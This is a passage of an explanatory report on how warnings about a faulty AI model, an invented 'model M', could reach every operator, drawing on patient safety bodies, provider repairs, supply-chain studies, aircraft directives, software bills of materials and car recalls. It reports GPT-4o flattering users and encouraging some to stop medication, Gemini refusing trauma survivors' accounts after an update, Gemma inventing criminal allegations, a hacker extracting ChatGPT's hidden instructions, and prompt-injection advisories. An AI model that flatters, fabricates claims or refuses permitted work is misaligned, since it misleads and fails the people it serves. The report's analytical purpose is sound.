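More channels may follow. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November 2026 a group of presidential advisers discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, notes that CISA has no role in the group, and that experts warned its absence could hamper the group's work with those operators.

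### Confidential reports in health care

In American health care, patient safety organisations confidentially collect and share information about harms of every kind, including those from wrong advice. The federal government lists these independent bodies under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies send them reports of errors and near misses. Each organisation studies its members' reports together and sends back lessons without identifying anyone.

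In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that health care organisations report AI-related safety events voluntarily and confidentially, through bodies such as these two, so that others can learn from the events.

This channel fits the invented example best. The 2005 law lets pharmacies use it as providers of care. The pharmacy chain could report the hospital stay without waiting for proof that M was at fault. Its patient safety organisation could then alert a second pharmacy chain that was also a member, and the clinic that uses M to write up consultations, if it had joined too.

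The alert has no deadline, however, and it depends on somebody at the organisation recognising that two or three reports concern the same model. That would be hard if a report gave only the assistant's brand name. Operators outside health care, such as the bank with a help desk, can't join. M's provider would not routinely receive the reports. The rules let health care providers share them with makers of products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, but a general-purpose language model is usually not such a product.

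There is little evidence that hospitals use this route for AI, partly because the reports are confidential and outsiders can't count them. Many events are probably never reported as AI events. Chow and colleagues' interviews revealed the lack of a settled definition of an AI adverse event, and a hospital without one may file a model's mistake as an ordinary medication error. The bodies that receive the reports do take the subject seriously. ECRI, a non-profit that runs a patient safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026. An annual list gets managers' attention, but it isn't specific enough to warn a pharmacy against relying on version 3 of M for questions about two particular medicines.

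### What legal protection changes

The 2005 law that set up the exchange also protects the reports that a hospital or pharmacy prepares for its patient safety organisation, and the organisation's analysis of them. This material is privileged, so with few exceptions nobody can use it in a lawsuit. The patient's medical record and other ordinary business records stay available to the patient's lawyers.

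This partly answers the objection that safe harbours deprive victims of evidence. In the invented example, the customer could still obtain the complaint log and the chat, but not the pharmacy chain's later discussion of what had gone wrong. But courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers reports that state law also requires a hospital to keep, and the AI Act and its American counterparts would require many more such records.

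Companies that share news of cyberattacks rely on another law, the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, it lets companies exchange signs of attacks, and defences against them, with each other and with the government, and protects them from liability for doing so. The law also shields these exchanges from antitrust claims, which removes one reason competitors avoid sharing. According to CNA, it covers some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

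The protection is next due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add definitions for AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senate committee chairman Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

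In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations told Congress that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty" that the law provides. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument about AI, warning that sharing quickly loses its value once companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. Both groups represent companies that would benefit from legal protection even if it didn't lead them to share more. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the law's two lapses could partly settle whether protection increases sharing.

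SAFE's draft, by contrast, has no safe harbour. Axios reports that its sponsors expect the security industry's habit of exchanging threat intelligence to be enough without one. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence that companies will share incidents, because a company loses nothing by supporting a draft but might lose a great deal by reporting a break-in by its own agent.

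SAFE's sponsors compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects people who report problems. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send it confidential accounts of things that nearly went wrong. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, instead of straight to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. The regulator has promised not to use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. SAFE would copy the confidentiality and the independent host but has no substitute for the waiver, which the Linux Foundation could not grant because only a regulator or a legislature can.

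The Forum addressed the problem with a 2025 contract, which its lawyers designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Six companies with large legal departments signed it. The 40 operators of M, most of which have never heard of each other, would find it very hard to do the same. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop an injured customer from asking a court for the documents.

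None of these protections would cover most warnings about M. A wrong answer about two medicines is not a cyberattack, so the 2015 law doesn't apply. The patient safety privilege would protect the pharmacy chain's report to its patient safety organisation, but not an email from the integrator to its other customers, or one from M's provider to the 20 operators it knows.

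## Can the provider fix the model for everyone instead?

To warn M's 40 operators, somebody has to find them, reach the right person at each and hope that person acts. Sharing a model exposes the operators to common-cause failure, but it also lets a provider that runs the model on its own servers repair it for all of them with one change. Every customer's next request then goes to the repaired version, whether or not the customer has heard of the harm.

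In the invented example with six steps that each succeed 80% of the time, an operator had a 26% chance of being safer after a harm elsewhere. With a central repair, somebody still has to notice the harm, record it and get the report to the provider, but making a repair that works replaces the last three steps (deciding to warn, reaching the right person and getting that person to act). Four steps at 80% give a 41% chance of success, and a success makes every operator on the repaired service safer.

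### Five ways to change a hosted model

A provider can change the default instructions, go back to an earlier version, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. OpenAI used the first two in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's default instructions to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and only the last two came after OpenAI had recognised the problem.

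New instructions take effect within hours and need no training, but a model doesn't always follow them. They also apply to only one product, so a change to ChatGPT's instructions would not affect a pharmacy assistant whose integrator writes its own.

A rollback is more thorough, but it only helps if the earlier version didn't have the flaw. If version 2 of M also understated the danger of the two medicines, going back to it would leave the flaw in place, and customers would lose any improvements made in version 3.

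M's provider could block any answer that names both medicines by adding a filter on its servers, without changing the model. This would also stop a pharmacist with a legitimate question, and it would miss customers who used a brand name the filter didn't recognise.

Retraining comes closest to removing the cause, but it produces a new model that may have new faults. The GPT-4o update itself came from retraining. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

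Withdrawing the model is the most certain method and the most disruptive. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department barred it from supplying them to foreign nationals. Although no harm in a deployment prompted this, the case shows that a provider can remove a hosted model from everyone at once. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. Customers had lost the two models for almost three weeks, although older Claude models stayed available. Few providers would withdraw a model from all their customers over a rare error about two medicines.

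### Who heard about the GPT-4o repair

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes said too little. After the rollback, it published a short notice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the update had been too flattering and that users now had an earlier version. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

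The provider did not ask users in either text to reconsider advice they had received between 24 and 29 April. In some cases the model had encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and the rollback improved only the answers they received afterward.

Outsiders had to guess what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and compared them. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

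Both of OpenAI's texts concern GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Developers whose products used an older, dated version through the API presumably never received the faulty update, so they had nothing to repair. But if a flaw has been there since release, as M's has, the provider's own app would get the repair first, and customers on a dated version might not get it at all.

### One model on three hosts

A hosted model may run in several places, and a fault can affect them differently. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models. The weights were fine, so checking them for a flaw would not have revealed the cause.

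The company offered Claude through its own service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI:

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong type of server | From 5 August, reaching 16% of requests in the worst hour | From 12 August, at most 0.18% of requests | From 27 August, under 0.0004% of requests |
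| Repair of that fault complete | By 16 September | By 18 September | By 16 September |
| Stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August to 2 September | None | None |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | Late August to 4 or 12 September, depending on the model | None | None |

At its peak, the first fault was almost 90 times as common on Anthropic's own service as on Bedrock. Other people's complaints would have given a Bedrock customer a poor idea of its own risk, and an engineer who looked only at Bedrock might have missed the fault.

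Repairing the faults took much less time than discovering them. Six weeks passed between the start of the first fault and the end of the repair, which rolled out over the last 14 days. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints until late in the month. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

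Anthropic kept customers updated through *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page. On 12 September, the company wrote that it had found the causes and taken measures against each. It marked the incident resolved on 17 September, around the time the fix finished rolling out to Bedrock.

### Customers who stay on an old version

Many companies build on a dated version of a model so that its behaviour won't change after they test it. If M's provider releases version 4 without the flaw, these operators keep using version 3 with the flaw until they switch or the provider retires it.

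Providers usually retire models slowly, for their customers' sake. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may be retired with two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety reasons. If ten of the 20 direct customers in the invented example stayed on version 3, they would have about 12 cases during six months' notice, at a rate of one harm in 50,000 conversations.

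GPT-4o's ordinary retirement shows how many separate endings one model can have. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change for developers. It lasted longer elsewhere:

| Where GPT-4o ran | When it ended |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| The "latest" ChatGPT version, for developers | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom assistants on business, enterprise and education plans | 3 April 2026 |
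| The May 2024 version, for developers | 23 October 2026 |

The third date comes from OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, but brought it back because some paying users wanted more time. None of this was a response to a harm. A safety withdrawal could go faster, but a provider would still have to take each of these steps. Some developers can also keep using a retired model after the final date by arranging dedicated capacity.

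Models that customers have trained further on OpenAI's service keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. But from 6 January 2027, even existing customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs there. A customer that finds a flaw in its model after that date could keep using the model but could not train a corrected version on the service.

OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model when it announces the model's retirement. A provider that can do this already has what it needs to warn its direct customers the same day.

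### Answers the model has already given

A repair changes only future answers. Suppose version 3 in the invented example had been in use for six months before the provider repaired it. The 20 direct customers have 200,000 conversations a month between them, so about 24 people would already have been harmed. Some others who had received the bad answer would still be taking both medicines.

Some bad answers also stay in use. If a direct customer is a hospital that writes discharge summaries with M, a summary that understates the danger stays in the patient's file, where the next doctor will read it. M's provider can't correct it, because the file belongs to the hospital and the provider has probably deleted its own log. Only the hospital can search its files, and it has no reason to unless somebody tells it what to look for. In the Therac-25 case, the Yakima clinic went back to an earlier patient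 only after its second accident, and surgeons then repaired her injury.

This is the strongest reason to send a warning even when the repair works perfectly. The warning can be very short, but it has to include the dates when the model started and stopped giving bad answers, so that operators know which records to check.

### When a silent repair breaks a safeguard

Operators build their own protections around a model's behaviour, so a change on the provider's servers can disable those protections. In the invented example, the pharmacy chain might have a filter that alerts staff when M's usual phrase "ask your pharmacist" appears. If a repaired version words its cautions differently, the alerts stop and nobody at the chain knows why.

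Something similar happened to developers using Google's Gemini in May 2025. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* describes software by Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, that helps survivors of sexual violence turn their accounts into reports for legal use. Google lets developers adjust how strictly its filters treat sensitive material, and Darcy had set them to allow these accounts. After an update, the model refused them anyway. Therapists, social workers and government agencies used the software, and some clients were cut off while telling their stories. Another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress disorder also stopped working.

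Developers soon linked such failures to a change of version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they complained that requests for the 25 March version of Gemini now went to the 6 May version, without any announcement. One posted a response from Google's service that named the May version. A reply in another thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, blamed the switch for the trouble with Darcy's software.

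Google had labelled both versions as previews, which its documentation said could change without notice, and at least one developer in the thread thought the complaints unreasonable for that reason. Google had confirmed only that it knew of Darcy's report and had not explained the cause. The update was an upgrade, but a safety repair delivered the same way would carry the same risk. One developer wrote that an outage would be better than a silent change, because the fault would at least be obvious.

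The switch also prevented retesting of the old model. According to the thread, the makers of a public coding benchmark found a mistake in their cost figures for the March version but couldn't rerun the test, because the old name now led to the new model. An operator that wanted to replay an incident on version 3 of M would have the same problem if the provider had replaced that version.

Even a provider's own safeguards can fail this way. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it repaired what it took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in another company's software, the third of that summer's faults. Anthropic's engineers did not foresee the effect of removing their own patch, and they are even less likely to foresee how a change would affect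 thousands of customers' filters and instructions.

Giving customers notice before every repair would solve this but leave people exposed in the meantime. For an urgent fault, the provider could repair first and tell customers the same day what it changed, so they can retest their own safeguards.

### When anyone can download the model

None of the five methods reaches the eight downloaded copies of M. Google met this limit in late 2025 with Gemma, its downloadable family of models. Gemma had invented criminal allegations against US senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to news articles that did not exist. Google removed it from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. According to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), developers could still use Gemma through the programming interface, and Google argued that it had never meant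 the model for factual questions from consumers. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* calls the model open-source, and the removal could not affect copies already downloaded. Three weeks later, the senator's office complained in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) that Google had still not given a meaningful response.

The operator of a downloaded model therefore has to make the repair, and it needs a warning to know that a repair is necessary. The best evidence on whether such warnings travel comes from *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe by January 2026. A common reason was the file format. Some older formats can contain program code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model, so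 an attacker can hide malicious code in them. A newer format, SafeTensors, avoids this.

Nguyen and colleagues searched the public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models. They also used the labels in which Hugging Face models declare what they were built from, and searched the apps that people run on Hugging Face's site:

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
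|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Derivative models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives with 22,963 downloads |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

One flagged model, which sorts text by sentiment, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 apps, and other developers had trained 24 derivative models from it. Only four of these had moved to the safer file format, while the rest had inherited the old one. Most of the 24 had never been scanned. Across the study, only 43 of the 419 derivatives were flagged themselves. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that warnings stay with the original model while the risk spreads through everything built on it.

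A warning would have helped many of these developers. The study identified 533 places where a program loaded a flagged file in a way that could run hidden code. In 261 of them, the loading software offered a safeguard that the developer had left out or switched off. Those developers could have protected themselves by changing a setting. The study recommends showing the warning when a program tries to download a flagged model, since many tools rely on the same few download functions.

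The counts show exposure, not harm. Nguyen and colleagues relied on the scanner's labels and didn't run the code, so they can't tell how many projects load the models. The most frequently mentioned model was a test file that Hugging Face made for automatic checks. The counts could also be too low, because an exact search misses projects that build the model's name while running. These were security flaws, which have better-developed warnings than any other kind of flaw, so a warning about M's answers on two medicines would probably spread no further.

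### A patch for models that others have trained further

Derivative models raise a second problem, because further training can weaken the original's safety behaviour. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured this loss in models published by third parties and tried to reverse it without retraining. They tested derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and a few larger ones. They used fifteen public tests with 12,538 prompts to give each model four scores out of 100, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general knowledge and reasoning.

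The patch works in three steps:

1. **Extract.** Run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and record its internal activity for each. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, that roughly represents "this request is harmful".
2. **Patch.** For each chosen weight matrix W, compute a small change, ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW). Here vᵀW measures how strongly W already pushes the model's activity along v. With λ = 0.2, the change makes that push 20% stronger.
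3. **Apply.** Add the same change to any model built on that original. An operator can remove it again at any time.

The first step takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor, and one patch serves a whole family of derivatives. The average results were modest:

| Change in points | Llama 1B (8 models) | Qwen 1.7B (4) | Llama 8B (4) | Qwen 27B (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall gap to the original, before the patch | −4.2 | −7.7 | −6.0 | −3.6 |
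| Patch: refusing harmful requests | +8.5 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.6 |
| Patch: refusing cyberattack help | +2.9 | +9.0 | +3.9 | +3.1 |
| Patch: answering harmless requests | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −7.6 |
| Patch: knowledge and reasoning | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Patch: overall | +2.3 | +2.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

On the small Llama models, the patch raised the score for refusing harmful requests from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. On the largest models, it increased refusals of harmless requests so much that the overall score fell slightly.

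The patch also lowered the overall scores of three of the eight small Llama models by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the averages don't show. When Han and Takahashi computed a new patch for one of them, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, its 1.8-point loss became a 0.5-point gain. The effect of a patch depends heavily on the choice of prompts, and an operator can't assume that a patch that works for the family will work for its own copy.

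The loss from further training is probably smaller than the Llama average suggests. One of the eight models is the raw Llama, before its maker trained it to follow instructions, so it never had the safety behaviour to lose. Without it, the average drop in refusing harmful requests shrinks from 4.9 points to about 3.1, and the drop for cyberattacks from 4.8 to about 0.6. The sample also came from well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made less safe.

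The scoring is noisy as well. Three AI judges decided whether each answer counted as a refusal, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. With a single judge, the measured effect of the patch on safety sometimes changed sign, so Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the gains as rough estimates. They tested fixed prompts, not attackers who adapt to the patch. They also warn that anyone could reverse the patch to weaken a model's refusals, so they plan to release it in stages.

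Such a patch would not correct M's answer about the two medicines, because it makes a model refuse more often without teaching it any facts. For a harm that refusals could prevent, M's provider could publish a patch for version 3 within a day. Each of the eight operators would still have to learn about the patch, work out whether its copy descends from version 3, and test whether the patch makes that copy better or worse.

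## What would it take to warn every deployment?

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft, companies install the same software and drivers own the same models of car, so a fault that one owner finds often matters to the others. Regulators and suppliers in all three fields have built ways to warn the other owners. M's operators could borrow parts of each system, and official figures show how well those parts work for aircraft and cars.

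### Airworthiness directives

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to deal with an unsafe condition in an aircraft, an engine or another aircraft product. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration issues one:

1. The manufacturer has to notify the FAA when it learns of a failure or defect in something it made.
2. An FAA review board decides whether the condition is unsafe and needs a directive.
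3. The FAA normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and then publishes the final rule. If the danger is imminent, it sends an emergency directive straight to the registered owners and operators.
4. The owners and operators carry out the order. Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), anyone who hasn't done so breaks the law again with every flight.

According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, an emergency directive binds only the people who receive it, so the FAA publishes it afterwards to bind everyone else.

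The FAA can act after a single accident if it finds that an unsafe condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter crashed in Louisville after its left engine came off during take-off. The FAA then barred all MD-11 freighters, including those at FedEx and Western Global Airlines, from flying until their operators had inspected them (Air Cargo News, 2025).

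The Airbus A320 offers a closer parallel to M, because the fault came from software. EASA (2026), the European aviation regulator, traces the case to a JetBlue flight on 30 October 2025. Airbus (2025) found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, and a recent software update had introduced the weakness. On 28 November Airbus alerted operators, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. Newer aircraft essentially needed the update reversed, which took a few hours at most, while some older ones needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft were still waiting for the fix.

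More than 98% of the fleet was safe again within three days of the alert. But the alert came four weeks after the flight, and most of the delay in the AI cases of 2026 also came before anyone understood the problem. A better warning system would not have shortened that early delay.

Airlines also comply with directives when there is no emergency. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Process Review* (2009) reports that the agency checked 5,628 directives at US airlines in 2008 and found 98% compliance. The review team included people from airlines and Boeing, who had an interest in a good result, but FAA inspectors did the checking.

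The same audit describes how airlines cancelled about 3,450 flights after inspectors questioned whether they had followed a directive on wiring in the wheel wells of MD-80 aircraft. There were a few real cases of non-compliance and some poor workmanship, but much of the trouble came from unclear instructions that people interpreted differently. The team recommended that instructions begin by explaining their safety purpose, and that manufacturers try them out with airlines before release. M's provider could similarly ask one pharmacy to follow a draft warning before sending it to everyone.

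Unwanted behavior in a model can't be cleanly patched, but a directive can instead require inspections or limit use, as the MD-11 order did. For example, it could require a pharmacist to answer certain questions.

A directive also applies to every listed aircraft even if somebody has modified the area in question. If the modification prevents the owner from following the instructions, the owner must propose another way to reach an acceptable level of safety. Applied to M, this rule would make a warning about version 3 cover every derivative model until its operator had tested it. The operator would do the testing because nobody else has the altered copy.

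### Vulnerability numbers, component lists and supplier statements

Software has too many owners for a regulator to write to each of them. The security industry therefore helps owners find out for themselves whether a flaw concerns them:

1. **Number.** A published vulnerability usually has a CVE number, so that everyone who writes about it means the same flaw.
2. **Component list.** The supplier gives customers a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a product and of the components inside those. Each entry has a producer, a name, a version and an identifier that other software can look up.
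3. **Match.** The customer's tools compare the list with new security advisories.
4. **Supplier statement.** A product can contain a flawed component without being at risk. In a format called VEX, the supplier states whether the product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from more than a dozen countries helped write, sets a demanding standard for the second step. If an SBOM doesn't list a component, a customer should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in that component doesn't affect them.

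In the invented example, the pharmacy chain's list would show that its chat assistant uses version 3 of M. When the provider published a numbered warning, the chain's tools would match it to the list even if the integrator had forgotten to write. The insurer's health line has a rule that sends medicine questions to a nurse. Once somebody had tested that the rule works, the insurer's supplier could give it a statement that the product is not affected.

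CISA said in 2023 that component lists should include AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the G7's first guidance on how to do this. For each model, the guidance recommends recording its name, version, producer, identifier and known weaknesses, along with the model it descends from and any known derivatives. It also recommends recording a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file changes.

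The guidance is voluntary, and the working group says a list can't protect anyone unless tools connect it to advisories. CISA's own update, published in July, covers AI software but adds no fields for it.

Three gaps would matter for M. An operator that converts its downloaded copy to run on smaller machines changes the copy's hash, so a tool that searches only for the original hash would miss it. The record of descent could close this gap if the operator fills it in. Customers of a hosted model can't calculate a hash because they never have the file. CISA warns that hosted services change so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both sides.

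The third gap concerns where the flaw would be recorded. The G7 list has a field that links to databases of known vulnerabilities, which suits security holes. A model's tendency to understate one danger fits more naturally under "known weaknesses and limitations" in the model's description, where a scanning tool probably wouldn't flag it.

### What security advisories leave out

Even for security flaws, advisories contain little information about AI. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. The standard fields give the affected package, its versions, the severity and the type of coding error, but not whether a language model plays any part. The researchers had to read the documentation of all 133 affected packages to find out.

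They then sorted 100 of the advisories into ten categories of language-model risk, and an advisory could belong to several:

| Category | Advisories (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Weak links among components and suppliers | 44 |
| Too much freedom for the model to act | 20 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack the model | 18 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 17 |
| Runaway use of resources | 17 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

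M's wrong answer would count as misinformation. Shifat and colleagues caution that the count of zero may reflect what people report rather than how often the problem occurs. GitHub's database is for flaws in code, so few people would think to report a wrong answer there. Either way, an operator that checked all 100 advisories would have found nothing like the medicine error.

Security teams don't always wait for a patch before publishing an advisory. About a fifth of these advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. The researchers also cite an earlier study of Python packages in which more than half of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed when they became public.

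Some people worry that this practice helps attackers by publishing flaws, and for some flaws they are right. A description of how to hijack the pharmacy's assistant would be useful to a criminal until every operator had fixed the flaw. Sending it privately reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If each of M's 40 operators had an independent 1% chance of leaking the message, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. A safer first message would name the version and the precaution but leave out the words that trigger the flaw, with details to follow once most operators have replied. The precaution may still give attackers a hint. The medicine error is different, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning about it and a customer could be hurt if it were kept quiet.

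### Too many warnings

Operators might also stop reading warnings if too many arrive. There is no direct evidence yet on alert fatigue among AI operators, because hardly anyone sends them warnings of this kind. The older systems show how to keep the number down.

Matching advisories to an operator's component list removes most of the irrelevant ones. The 295 advisories in Shifat and colleagues' study concerned 133 packages, or about 2.2 per package. An operator that used five average packages and had a complete component list would have had to read about 11 advisories in 13 months instead of 295. A supplier statement can remove more, and CISA presents this as one use of such statements.

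Matching can't help if one model generates too many warnings, though. M may be wrong about hundreds of pairs of medicines, and every warning would match every operator of version 3. Somebody has to decide which errors need a warning and combine related ones, as the FAA's review board does for aircraft. The FAA issued about 250 directives a year at the time of its audit, and airlines complied with 98% of those it checked. That is encouraging, but airlines employ engineers to read directives and face penalties for ignoring them, while a small clinic that uses M to write up consultations has no such staff or penalties.

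### Recalls and the count of who has acted

Car recalls are the best source of figures on what happens when the recipients are less professional. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect has to do the following:

1. Report the defect, the affected vehicles and the planned remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).
2. Write to owners within 60 days. If the remedy isn't ready, the maker sends an interim notice and a second one later.
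3. Report for eight quarters, and then annually for three years, how many vehicles it has repaired, how many needed no repair and how many owners it could not reach.

Each car has its own identification number, so an owner can also look up open recalls without waiting for a letter. NHTSA calculates the result from the makers' reports:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

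NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that major makers had remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022 by the fifth quarter of each recall. More than a third were still unrepaired, despite free repairs and letters to every known owner. The completion rate ranged from 52% for recalls issued in 2015 to 69% for those issued in 2022. NHTSA's goal is 100% for every recall, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

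Recalls seem to work much better when the remedy is available quickly. When makers told owners within 60 days that a remedy was available, about 80% of vehicles got it, compared with about 50% when the remedy took a year. NHTSA suspects that some owners lose interest after hearing that they can't have the repair yet, but it doesn't have the data to confirm this, and the slowest recalls may also have been harder for other reasons. For M, this is a reason to send a warning only when it includes something the operator can do the same day.

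Recalls of newer cars do better, reaching 84% when the oldest vehicle was at most three years old. This is probably in part because dealers still have the first buyer's address, while later owners are harder to find. Downloaded copies of M have a similar problem from the first day, since the provider may never have had an address for whoever downloaded them.

The gap between 98% for aircraft and 61% for cars reflects more than legal force, since the aircraft figure comes from checks of airlines' records and the car figure from counts of repaired vehicles. There are also far fewer airlines than car owners, and airlines are better staffed. M's 40 operators fall somewhere in between.

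### Who would keep the list of operators?

Directives and recalls both depend on a list of owners. The US aircraft register contains about 300,000 civil aircraft, according to GAO. Keeping it accurate is difficult even though registration is required. In 2024 testimony, GAO said that 12 of its recommendations to the FAA were still open, including some on verifying who the owners are.

Only parts of such a register exist for AI. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, suggests linking governments' registers of AI systems to incident reports, and listing systems before anything goes wrong. The registers Turri describes give a system's purpose, inputs, outputs, techniques and responsible parties. Without the model's version, though, nobody could use them to find the operators of version 3.

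Companies would object to a fuller register because it would expose business secrets. An integrator may not want competitors to know which model it uses, and it may fear that M's provider would approach its customers directly. CISA lets the author of a component list withhold information if the list says so, and customers may then treat the list as incomplete.

Car recalls offer a better compromise, because carmakers report totals to NHTSA without owners' names. M's integrators could keep their own customer lists, forward each warning themselves and tell the provider only how many customers they had written to and how many had replied. The totals would be hard to check, though. NHTSA acknowledges that it can't independently verify the carmakers' figures.

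Across these systems, AI has the following parts so far:

| Part | What the older systems use | What AI has now |
|---|---|---|
| Stable names | Aircraft type, CVE number, car identification number | Dated version names that each provider defines, and in at least one case an old name that led to a newer model |
| Component lists | SBOMs that tools can read | Voluntary G7 guidance since May 2026 |
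| Register | Aircraft register, carmakers' owner records | Each provider's list of direct customers, and scattered public registers |
| Format for warnings | Directives, security advisories, VEX statements | Formats for reporting flaws, such as FLARE-AI, but no agreed one for warning operators about a model's behaviour |
| Acknowledgement | Compliance records, quarterly recall counts | Emails and status pages, with no public count of who acted |

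Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The group ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security tasks, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. The consultation was about security, so the rankings are weak evidence of demand for warnings about wrong answers.

### A sample warning for model M

This warning for the invented example combines parts of all three systems. The names, dates and test results are invented too.

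| Field | Text | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Number | M-017, first issue, 7 September | CVE numbers |
| Purpose | To stop people from taking medicines A and B together on M's advice | The FAA review's advice on instructions |
| Affected | Version 3 on every host, and every downloaded, converted or further-trained copy of it until a test shows otherwise. This includes chat, summaries and notes | Directives on modified aircraft |
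| Not known to be affected | Version 4, which gave no bad answer in 300 tries | VEX statements |
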